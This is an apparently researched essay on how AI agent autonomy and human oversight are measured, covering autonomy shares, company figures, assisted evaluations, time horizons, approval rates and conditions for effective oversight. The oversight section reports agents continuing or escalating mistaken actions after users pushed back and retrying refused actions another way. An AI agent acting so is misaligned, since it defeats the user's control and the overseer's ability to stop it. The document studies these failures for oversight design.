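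The share of a company's code that AI writes has a similar weakness. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate "lots of very low value code". Like the extra lookups in the database run, this code adds to the total without replacing anything people did. A reader of the blog objected more broadly that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't reflect how AI changes *what work* a company does. If agents run a hundred experiments that nobody would otherwise have attempted, AI's share of the work goes up, though people may be doing as much as before.

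### Which human acts count?

Even with the unit and weights fixed, it can be unclear whether hᵢ should be 0 or 1. Almost every run starts with a human instruction. If that instruction counts as involvement in everything that follows, all of those runs have an autonomy share of 0%. If it doesn't count, a one-line request and a ten-page specification can produce the same share, although the specification leaves the agents far less to decide. The hackers' choice of targets, for example, was an instruction that mattered enormously. A reasonable solution is to start counting after the initial request and to publish, or at least describe, the request next to the share.

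Approving a plan raises a similar problem. Suppose one of the six human acts in the database run was approving a plan for the next 400 calls, and no one handled those calls individually. If the planned calls still count as done without human involvement, the share by tool calls stays at 99.4%. If the approval counts as involvement in them, people were involved in 406 calls and the share drops to 59.4%. The lower figure is fairer if the plan listed the records to delete and the agents kept to the list, but the higher one is fairer if the plan was just "clean up old records" and the agents worked out the rest.

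The share usually leaves out work that people do after a run. If someone spends an hour checking the finished database, people have been active for 90 of 360 minutes, and the share by time falls from 90% to 75%. This hour is easy to miss because the agents' trace may not record it. It can also be the most demanding human work in the job. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A share calculated on the day of release would have left out the work of finding and fixing the errors, whoever did it.

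Failed work can also raise the share. Suppose the agents spent 100 of the original 300 minutes, without human involvement, on an approach they later abandoned. The share is 90% if those minutes count but 85% if they don't, since people were active for 30 of the remaining 200 minutes. Dead ends are a normal part of human work too, which is a good reason to include them, but it lets agents look more autonomous by wasting time when nobody is involved. In the espionage case, Anthropic didn't specify whether its 80 to 90% covered all the targets or only the few successful intrusions.

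### A share of tasks finished alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), which covers how the company's researchers use coding agents, includes estimates that count only tasks agents complete successfully without human intervention, not those they fail unsupervised. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

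A task counts towards the 46% only if the agent worked alone and succeeded. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks. They finish 46 alone and 20 with help, and fail at the other 34, including 30 where nobody intervened. OpenAI's method gives 46% and is more demanding than two alternatives. The share of successes that needed no help is 46 out of 66, or 70%. The share of all tasks without human involvement, which the formula gives if each task is a unit, is 76%, because it also counts those 30 failures.

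The remaining 54% includes tasks that agents finished with help, so it is not a failure rate. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without intervention at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's summary of Udinmwen's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half* (2026) describes the other 75% as failures, stating that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks", but some of these may have been successes in which a researcher stepped in once.

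OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), shows more clearly how often that happens. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. The overall success rate for tasks of that length was therefore more than twice the rate of success without help. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents needed more help on the uncertain tasks, or failed at them more often, leaving them out made the agents look better. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some of these details may not apply to it.

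Which tasks are counted matters even more than how they are labeled. The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it excludes work they kept for themselves. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents produced. The agents were therefore not doing 46% of OpenAI's research, or even 46% of its two-to-four-hour tasks.

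OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which would move the figure even if the agents stayed the same. The two success rates show how large this effect could be. If half of delegated tasks were monitoring and half were writing code to run models, agents would complete 52% alone. If the mix shifted to 80% monitoring, they would complete 68%, with no improvement at either kind of task. The doubling since March is probably not all due to the mix, given how much models improved in that time, but the published figures don't separate the effect of the mix from that of better models.

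In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 76% of the combined hours. Researchers were starting and steering agents during many of those hours, so this figure doesn't measure the share of work done without human involvement. Running more agents in parallel would also increase the percentage, even if nobody used what they produced.

Anthropic publishes a percentage that sounds comparable to OpenAI's 46% but counts work done under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. The Rundown AI reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude must complete most of it from a broad prompt under this supervision. Anthropic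 weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI's agents are nearly twice as autonomous. OpenAI's figure excludes any task in which a person intervened, while Anthropic's allows supervision throughout. Anthropic's figure is a share of its AI research and development work, while OpenAI's is a share of only the tasks that researchers gave to agents. The stricter definition of involvement lowers OpenAI's figure and the narrower total raises it, so there is no simple way to convert one figure into the other.

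### The precedent of self-driving cars

Regulators have long experience with this kind of ratio. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report each year how far the cars drove and how often there were "disengagements", when the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. Cars with testing permits drove more than nine million miles in the year to 30 November 2025, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026).

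Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate in California had fallen by half to 0.09 per 1,000 miles, or one disengagement every 11,017 miles. If each mile is a unit of work and each disengagement affects a single mile, the autonomy share is 99.99%. This figure is less precise than it looks, because it depends on a safety driver's judgement about when to take over and a company's judgement about whether to report it.

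Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* examined reports from 19 companies for the year to November 2017. The rules left room for judgement, so some companies might report an event while others left out a nearly identical one, and readers were "essentially at the mercy" of those choices. Engineers sometimes disengaged the system deliberately to test it, which could make a careful company look worse. Companies could also test more in simulation or in other states, and that driving wouldn't appear in the California figures.

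Many of the companies that filed the reports came to reject the ratio. In Claims Journal (2020), Chris Urmson, the chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, called it misguided as a benchmark of progress and argued that the quality of the miles mattered more. A mile on an empty road at noon counts the same as a mile through crowded junctions at night, just as a routine lookup and the deletion of a customer's record each count as one tool call. Waymo had promoted its own rate in 2019, but *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, an article from the law firm Fenwick, quotes the company as saying that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology.

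The companies had an interest in avoiding unflattering comparisons, but Waymo's record was good enough to advertise, so its objection is harder to dismiss as self-serving. The ratio can also give a manager who wants a better figure a reason to discourage caution, because a safety driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble lowers the car's apparent autonomy. People who supervise AI agents would face the same pressure if their employer advertised how seldom they intervened.

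California's reports still have advantages over most claims about AI agents. Companies must file them, the state publishes them, and they all cover the same twelve months. Claims Journal suggested that a better measure would require fuller descriptions of what the car was doing at each disengagement. The equivalent for agents would be a short account of every human intervention. That would be practical for the six interventions in the database run, but not for a company with millions of runs.

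### What a published share should state

Readers need at least six pieces of information to interpret a share. The table lists them for the 99.4% from the database run, assuming that two of the company's engineers labelled the trace.

| Item | Question | Answer for the 99.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What counts as one piece of work? | One tool call, with each repeated attempt counted separately |
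| Weights | Do some units count more than others? | No, deleting a record counts the same as reading one |
| Definition of involvement | Which human acts make a unit count as human? | Any instruction, answer, approval, interruption or correction that concerned that call; the initial request doesn't count, and approval of a plan doesn't extend to later calls |
| Period | Which runs and dates does the share cover? | One run of 300 minutes |
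| Exclusions | What did the company leave out? | Checking after the run; failed and abandoned calls are included |
| Labeller | Who decided whether a human was involved? | Two of the company's engineers, who read the whole trace |

With these answers, a reader can tell that the figure would rise if the agents made more routine calls, and that it gives no extra weight to irreversible actions. The answers also show what a second labeller would have to repeat to check the 99.4%, though they don't prove it is accurate.

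The choice of labeller matters because missing a few human acts can change the result a lot when there are few units. If the engineers overlooked three of the six decisions that people made, the share by decision points would be 92.5% instead of 85%. AI companies increasingly use AI to label the units. OpenAI used a classifier for its September figures, Claude helped to rate Claude's share of Anthropic's research, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. An AI labeller may be as accurate as a tired engineer, and it can read far more records. A company could let readers judge the AI's accuracy by having people label a random sample of the same units and publishing how often they disagreed with the AI, with separate rates for human acts that the AI missed and human acts that it wrongly recorded.

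## How is autonomy measured, in tests and in real use?

Developers can calculate the share of work an agent does without people only from past runs, so they need a test to rate an agent before anyone uses it. Tests and usage records can give very different impressions of the same agent, because tests measure what it can do alone, while usage records measure how often people let it work without intervening.

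### Adding help until the agent passes

Feng and colleagues, whose levels run from L1 (the user operates the agent) to L5 (the user only observes), propose a test that they call an assisted evaluation. In an ordinary benchmark, the agent works through a set of tasks by itself and the tester reports how many it completes. In an assisted evaluation, a user stands by to help. The tester picks a pass mark, T, and follows three steps:

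1. Run the agent on the tasks without any help. If its score reaches T, it is an L5 agent.
2. If it falls short, run the tasks again with a more involved user. The user begins by only approving or rejecting actions, as at L4, then gives feedback and preferences, as at L3, and so on down the scale. The user logs all the help given.
3. When the score reaches T, compare the log with the descriptions of the five levels and assign the one that fits.

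Suppose a developer tests an agent on 50 reports like the one about AI and the US economy. T is 80%, so at least 40 must be acceptable. The results below are invented.

| Round | Help from the user | Acceptable reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29 of 50 | 58% |
| 2 | Approvals and passwords | 36 of 50 | 72% |
| 3 | Feedback and preferences | 42 of 50 | 84% |

The agent passes in round 3, so it is at L3. It would have been at L4 with a pass mark of 70%, and at L2 or L1 with 90%, so the level means little unless the pass mark, T, is also given.

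Luck also matters when there are only fifty tasks. An agent that produces an acceptable report 75% of the time has about a 26% chance of getting at least 40 out of 50, which would end the test a round early and give the agent too high a level. The user's skill also affects the result. An economist who gives "feedback" could fix reports that a novice couldn't, so testers need to agree on what the user may contribute before they can compare levels.

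The procedure takes a lot of testing, since an agent needs five rounds to reach L1. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects, then reducing the help if the agent passes and increasing it if the agent fails.

### Needing help and waiting for it

The main objection to assisted evaluation is that it measures the least help an agent needs, which depends partly on the agent's capability and can differ from the freedom it has in use. Whether this is a flaw depends on the definition of autonomy. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which is roughly what an assisted evaluation measures. But Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which a developer *designed* the agent to operate without its user.

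The test does detect some design choices. If the software won't continue until someone approves the report's format, the agent gets stuck in round 1, when nobody answers, and can't be rated L5. But if the agent asks about the format and chooses one itself when nobody replies, it can pass round 1 and be rated L5. A user who always answers would see the same question from both agents.

The opposite error is more worrying. Suppose a weak agent has permission to do everything and never asks for advice. The tester rates it L3 because it fails on its own and succeeds only when a user volunteers detailed feedback. But its owner can still leave it running unsupervised, and it will then make mistakes that no one is there to catch.

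Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would cap an agent's level of autonomy for a particular model, set of prompts and tools, and environment. To get a certificate, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body could be a government institute, a company or a nonprofit such as METR, which tests AI models. It would run its own private evaluations before issuing the certificate. If the developer later added a tool, such as one that edits a database, they would need to renew the certificate.

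A certificate states that an agent will involve its user at least a certain amount. An assisted evaluation can't establish this, because an agent that needs advice may not wait for it. A better test would give the agent opportunities to act without its user. For example, the tester could stay silent whenever the agent reached an irreversible step and count how often it went ahead anyway. If the agent waited in all 100 trials, the tester could be 95% confident that it would go ahead less than about 3% of the time, which would still allow up to about 300 unapproved actions in a deployment with 10,000 such steps.

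Feng and colleagues also warn that an agent isn't necessarily safe because it needs help. Some AI companies' safety policies set risk thresholds by whether an agent can complete a task, such as earning its own revenue, without help. But an agent that needs one click from a user to succeed poses much the same risk as one that succeeds alone.

### Inspecting the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon and colleagues assess an agent's autonomy from its code, without running the agent. They score the orchestration code, the software that runs the agent and connects it to its tools, on impact and oversight. Impact covers the actions available to the agent and the environment in which it acts. Oversight covers how the code organises the work, whether it includes a human in the loop, and how well people can observe what happens. Cihon and colleagues demonstrate the method on AutoGen, a framework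 for building groups of agents, and on some applications.

Inspecting code costs less than a long series of test runs, and it can show that an agent is able to spend real money without letting it do so. It may be especially useful for groups of agents, because an inspector can often tell whether an approval step in the code waits for a person or accepts an answer from another agent. An autonomy level based on "the user" can hide that distinction.

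Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how the user and the agent interact. The code may require a click before every email is sent, but it doesn't show whether anyone reads the emails. It also may not specify when the agent asks questions, because that behaviour can come from the model's training. Inspection is therefore better at finding fixed limits than at predicting how much help an agent will seek. The inspector also needs to know which settings the customer has turned on.

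### Task length in human time

METR publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do alone. It resembles the first round of an assisted evaluation, repeated on tasks of many lengths. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to attempt it. They then run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is:

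P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, P(t) is the agent's chance of success, and *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If H is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 3-hour task.

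In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the agent was passing most of the available tasks and few hard ones were left to show where it would start to fail. METR (2026) had enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January. Of these, 31 would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

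*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer could check the answer but did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. An agent working without people also has to judge what is worth doing and when to ask, so a time horizon based on checkable tasks probably overstates how well it would manage alone.

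Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

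Horizons are also shorter on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with the lengths of tasks agents complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the estimates from another capability index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR would also expect a gap, since it cautions that its tasks are tidier than real jobs and that its human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who already knows the project.

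The hours in a time horizon describe how long a person would need to do a task. METR states on its page that they do not describe how long an agent can run unattended. The agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

### How long people leave Claude Code alone

Anthropic measured running time directly in its February 2026 study, which drew on two sources. Claude Code provided complete sessions, but it is a single product that people mostly use for programming. Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses its models, provided individual tool calls from thousands of customers but no complete sessions.

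Anthropic timed each "turn" in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly the same, so the increase was concentrated in a few very long turns.

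Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Suppose a planner gives three workers 20 minutes of work each. The turn lasts an hour if they work one after another, but only 20 minutes if they work in parallel, though the agents do the same amount of work without people in both cases. A faster model also shortens the turn without reducing the work. Anthropic's Fast Mode produces output 2.5 times as quickly, which could cut a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes. For groups of agents, a better measure would add up the time each agent worked between human actions.

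These effects also make it hard to compare turns with METR's horizons. Suppose an agent spends 20 minutes on a task that would take a person two hours. METR would treat it as a two-hour task, while Anthropic would record a 20-minute turn, or two 10-minute turns if the agent stopped halfway to ask a question. A turn can also be long because the agent is stuck, whereas a horizon depends on success.

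Anthropic compares tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, the figure for Opus 4.5, with the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasts about 42 minutes. It warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, but concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The comparison gives this conclusion little support, because speed alone could explain the whole difference. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes.

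Anthropic also reports that, in its own staff's sessions, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This supports the claim that people can safely intervene less, although Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which succeeded. It is weaker evidence that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, because stronger models became available during those months and would need less help anyway.

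### Approvals, interruptions and questions

In the earlier comparison of new and experienced Claude Code users, full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions to over 40% by a user's 750th session, while interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared was an unusually heavy user, averaging about five sessions a day. Some of the difference may reflect which people keep using the product that much, rather than what they learn from experience.

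The higher interruption rate also does not necessarily mean closer supervision. In a hypothetical case, a new user's turns contain five actions each and an experienced user's contain twenty. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user interrupts 9%, the new user interrupts once per 100 actions and the experienced user once per 222. The experienced user interrupts a larger share of turns but lets more than twice as many actions pass between interruptions.

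Claude also stopped itself to ask for clarification, and did so more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 of its own stops and 500,000 human interruptions:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user pick an approach | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details | 32% |
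| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or overdoing it | 17% |
| Because the request was unclear or left something out | 13% | They could now manage without more help | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step personally | 7% |
| To have an action approved | 11% | They changed their minds about the requirements | 5% |

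On Feng and colleagues' scale, a user who chooses between approaches resembles a consultant, and one who supplies a password resembles an approver. The same user can play both roles within an hour. Only some of Claude's stops are evidence of good judgement about when to ask, since Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### A million tool calls, labelled by an AI

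Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude label each one in context. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% (about 8,000 calls) appeared irreversible. Anthropic's post gives no separate rate of human involvement for the irreversible calls. As with the customer database, that rate could be very different from the rate for all calls.

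The autonomy share is 27%, since humans were involved in the other 73% of calls. But when Anthropic's researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involved, but sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. For example, a transcript might include a user's message only because the agent was moderating it. In a group of agents, a planner's instruction to a worker may also look like something a person typed.

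A standard formula corrects a percentage for labelling errors of this kind. It uses two measures of the labeller's accuracy. Sensitivity is the proportion of calls with a human that the labeller correctly marks as having one. Specificity is the proportion of calls *without* a human that it correctly marks as having none. If *p* is the true share of calls with a human, the labeller will report:

observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

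The first part is the calls that the labeller correctly marks as human, and the second is the calls it wrongly marks as human. Solving for *p* gives:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Claude's "no human" labels were nearly always right, so it missed very few humans and its sensitivity is close to 1. The post doesn't report how often Claude labelled a call as involving a human when none was involved. If specificity is 0.8 and sensitivity is taken as 1, the true share is (0.73 + 0.8 − 1) / (1 + 0.8 − 1), or about 66%. In a sample of 800 calls, 530 would then involve a human and 270 would not. Claude would label all 530 correctly and mislabel 54 of the 270 as involving a human, for a total of 584, or 73% of 800.

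| Invented specificity | Corrected human involvement | Calls without people |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 45% |

Surprisingly, in the same data, people appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If specificity is 0.8 for both, the correction widens the gap, to about 84% and 59%. Labelling errors alone could explain the gap only if specificity on simple tasks fell to about 0.32, which would mean that Claude wrongly labelled about two out of three calls without a human as having one. The difference is therefore probably real. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in long jobs, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks.

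Anthropic describes its estimates as an upper bound on human involvement, but they are an upper bound only on the involvement that Claude could detect in the context of a call. A customer's employee might check every result later in a separate system, and the call would still appear to have no human involvement.

Anthropic also can't reliably join separate API calls into sessions, so the percentage of calls that involve a person doesn't show how many runs finished without one. Suppose 100 runs make ten calls each, and 730 of the 1,000 calls involve a person. People might have supervised 73 runs throughout and been absent from the other 27, or they might have taken part in seven or eight calls of every run. Sampling by call gives long jobs more weight. One coding run with 200 calls counts as much as 100 restaurant bookings with two calls each, and software engineering made up nearly half of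 the sample.

Claude also scored calls from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar calls. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Anthropic treats these scores as rough comparisons, and it could not tell whether the trades were real. Many of the riskiest calls appeared to be security tests. The study therefore describes how customers use the API in both simulations and deployments.

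These figures predate automatic approval as a default in coding tools. Users who turn on automatic approval themselves have made a choice, but when it is the default, they may have it on only because they never opened the settings. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but its data ends in April 2026 and doesn't show how people behave under the newer default.

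### What companies report about their agents

Surveys can cover agents from many developers and human checks that a model provider never sees. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent developers for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Their main results cover 86 systems in live use or in pilots. Of the 60 systems with reported step counts, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

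The interviews help explain these low numbers. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Some gave agents read-only access to data, so an agent investigating a fault would write a bug report and leave the repair to an engineer. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with automatic checks. Teams had given up some capability in order to keep control, which supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is partly a design choice.

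With only 60 answers, the margin of error on the 68% would be about 12 percentage points even if the sample were random. Pan and colleagues drew their sample largely from their professional networks, courses and events, and they caution against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

Short runs in most systems are compatible with Anthropic's finding that some turns last most of an hour. Pan and colleagues count each system once, however much work it does, while Anthropic samples individual tool calls. If 68 systems took five steps each and 32 took 200 each, the short-running systems would be the majority but would account for only 5% of the steps. About 95% of the tool calls in a sample like Anthropic's would then come from the long-running systems.

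A more recent survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked companies with autonomous agents about changes to live systems that rely only on automated checks. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share allowing some of these changes, or building towards them within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The August figure combines 32% that already allow some of these changes with 24% that are building towards them. Companies seem to be becoming more cautious, but the fall could reflect cancelled plans, with no change in how much freedom any agent had.

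Differences in who answered could also explain part of the drop. The July and August surveys had separate, self-selected groups of respondents, with 140 in August. The share fell among final purchasing decision-makers too, from 88% to 61%, so the larger number of them in August doesn't explain the drop. The share of companies expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%. These results are reasonable evidence that the August respondents were more cautious, but weaker evidence about companies in general.

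The results of other surveys also depend heavily on the question asked. According to Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026), the technology vendor Caylent found that 98% of business leaders would let agents change live systems autonomously "under specific conditions". The 98% would include even a leader who insisted on very strict conditions. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI can act on its own. That describes what the systems are able or allowed to do, but not how often they do it.

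| Source | What the figure describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Current practice: at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% of 60 systems |
| Plumb | Current practice: some unreviewed changes to live systems | 32% of companies with agents |
| Plumb | Current practice and plans for the next year | 56% of companies with agents |
| Campus Technology | Willingness, under conditions | 98% of leaders |
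| Pogorelec | Ability or permission to act alone | Over half of decision-makers |

Surveys can also show where tests fail to predict behaviour in use. In the August survey that Plumb describes, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed testing and then caused a failure that affected customers within the past year. Each company counts once, however many features it released, so this figure is not a failure rate for agents.

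## When does a human's approval count as oversight?

Clicking "approve" is always human involvement, but it counts as oversight only if the person could have noticed a problem and would then have stopped it.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat oversight mainly as a way to reduce risk, as does Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. They argue that a person can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would avert it (causal power) and the person knows about that action (epistemic access), can carry it out (self-control) and wants to (fitting intentions). The table applies these conditions to an agent that asks for permission.

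| Condition | What the person needs | An approval that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that would change the outcome | After a refusal, the agent does the same thing another way |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation to choose well | The prompt names a script but doesn't show what the script does |
| Self-control | Alertness, and the ability to follow through on a decision | After hundreds of prompts, the person no longer reads them |
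| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk | The person has a deadline and clicks whatever keeps the work moving |

Oversight is effective only if all four conditions hold, though how much knowledge or power is enough depends on the situation. Time matters because someone with two seconds to decide may lack epistemic access, and someone whose chance to intervene has passed lacks causal power. In the invented report-writing run, the person who approved the format lacked epistemic access to the outdated employment table.

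A person can lack causal power over an agent even when it has a "reject" button. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents, covers 42 failed interventions with less autonomous agents. In 25 of them, the agent continued or escalated its mistaken actions after the user pushed back. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

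Many prompts also give people too little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script. Approving it lets the agent run any code the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports in that study. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative (some reports had both problems).

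Developers call it approval fatigue when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that people may keep approving out of habit or under delivery pressure, so repeated approval isn't evidence of trust. Sterz and colleagues warn of a related role conflict, in which the person who oversees a system also relies on its output. A developer who supervises a coding agent is usually in that position, since every rejection delays their own project.

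Sterz and colleagues also regard the first three conditions, causal power, epistemic access and self-control, as the conditions for moral responsibility. On this view, logging who clicked "approve" doesn't establish that they were responsible for the outcome. People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In a drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

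### How to measure it

The four conditions describe what a person needs, and testers can use five measures to find out how well the person does the job.

| Measure | What testers record |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | The share of harmful or faulty actions that the person stops |
| False-alarm rate | The share of harmless actions that the person rejects |
| Response time | The time from the first sign of a problem until the person acts, compared with the time left to prevent harm |
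| Workload | The time and mental effort that supervision takes |
| Recovery | The share of detected errors that the person manages to correct or undo |

Suppose an agent is deleting 1,000 records at 50 a second. A person who notices after 15 seconds and needs another 10 to find the stop button is five seconds too late. An approval prompt removes this problem, because the agent waits for an answer.

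A low workload isn't always a good sign. Sterz and colleagues point out that an uneventful job can make anyone's mind wander, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends stimulating tasks for this reason. Supervision can also be demanding even when agents reduce the overall workload. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

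Testers need both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because anyone can stop every dangerous action by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people use AI, combines the two rates with formulas from signal detection theory:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

H is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. d′ measures how well a person tells dangerous actions from harmless ones, and c measures how much evidence they need before they reject an action.

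Suppose one reviewer stops 80% of dangerous actions and rejects 20% of harmless ones, while another stops 50% and rejects 5%. Their d′ scores are almost the same, at about 1.7 and 1.6, so they are about equally good at recognising danger. They differ in c, which is 0 for the first reviewer and about 0.8 for the second, who is more reluctant to reject actions. A company's choice between them should depend on whether it would lose a database or a few minutes if a dangerous action were missed.

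### Why approval rates say so little

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company infers that many users approve reflexively, although it accepts that most requests are probably safe. If nearly all requests are safe, even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The table shows this for 1,000 hypothetical requests, 10 of them dangerous.

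| Reviewer | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99% | 100% |
| Overcautious | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% | 100% |
| Inattentive | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% | 0% |

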